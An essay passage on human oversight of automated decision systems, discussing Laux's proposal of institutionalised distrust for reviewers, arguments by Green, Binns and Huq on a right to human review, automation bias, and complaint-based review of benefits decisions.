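In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), the legal scholar Johann Laux accepts that reviewers are fallible and proposes designing institutions around that fact. He borrows from democratic government, which uses limited terms, published reasons and courts to guard against officials who perform badly. Overseers of AI would likewise have to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods and decide some matters collectively, and outsiders could inspect and challenge their work. He also finds that the AI Act specifies too little about what developers must do to make oversight effective.

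Limiting reviewers' terms might help when they have grown used to a reliable system. Collective decisions are less certain to help, because automation bias affects teams too. Laux's principles mainly address the people and institutions doing the reviewing, so they would complement a duty to correct the system rather than replace it.

Others defend human review for reasons that do not depend on how many errors it catches. Green cites Reuben Binns, who argues that individual justice needs human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context. Green also cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. On this view, someone who may lose benefits is entitled to have a person consider the case, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Aziz Huq, whom Green also cites, doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision.

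A low detection rate does not refute this defence, but the defence does not excuse nominal review. The benefits clerk, for example, has not meaningfully considered a claimant's circumstances.

Reviewing a case after a complaint may work better than routine approval. The claimant can supply facts the model lacked, such as a letter from an employer about irregular hours, and the complaint gives the reviewer a reason to suspect an error. Green objects that this puts the burden on people already harmed by a decision, many of whom do not know their rights or cannot wait for a correction. The developer could still learn where its system fails if the office counts successful complaints and passes them on to the developer.
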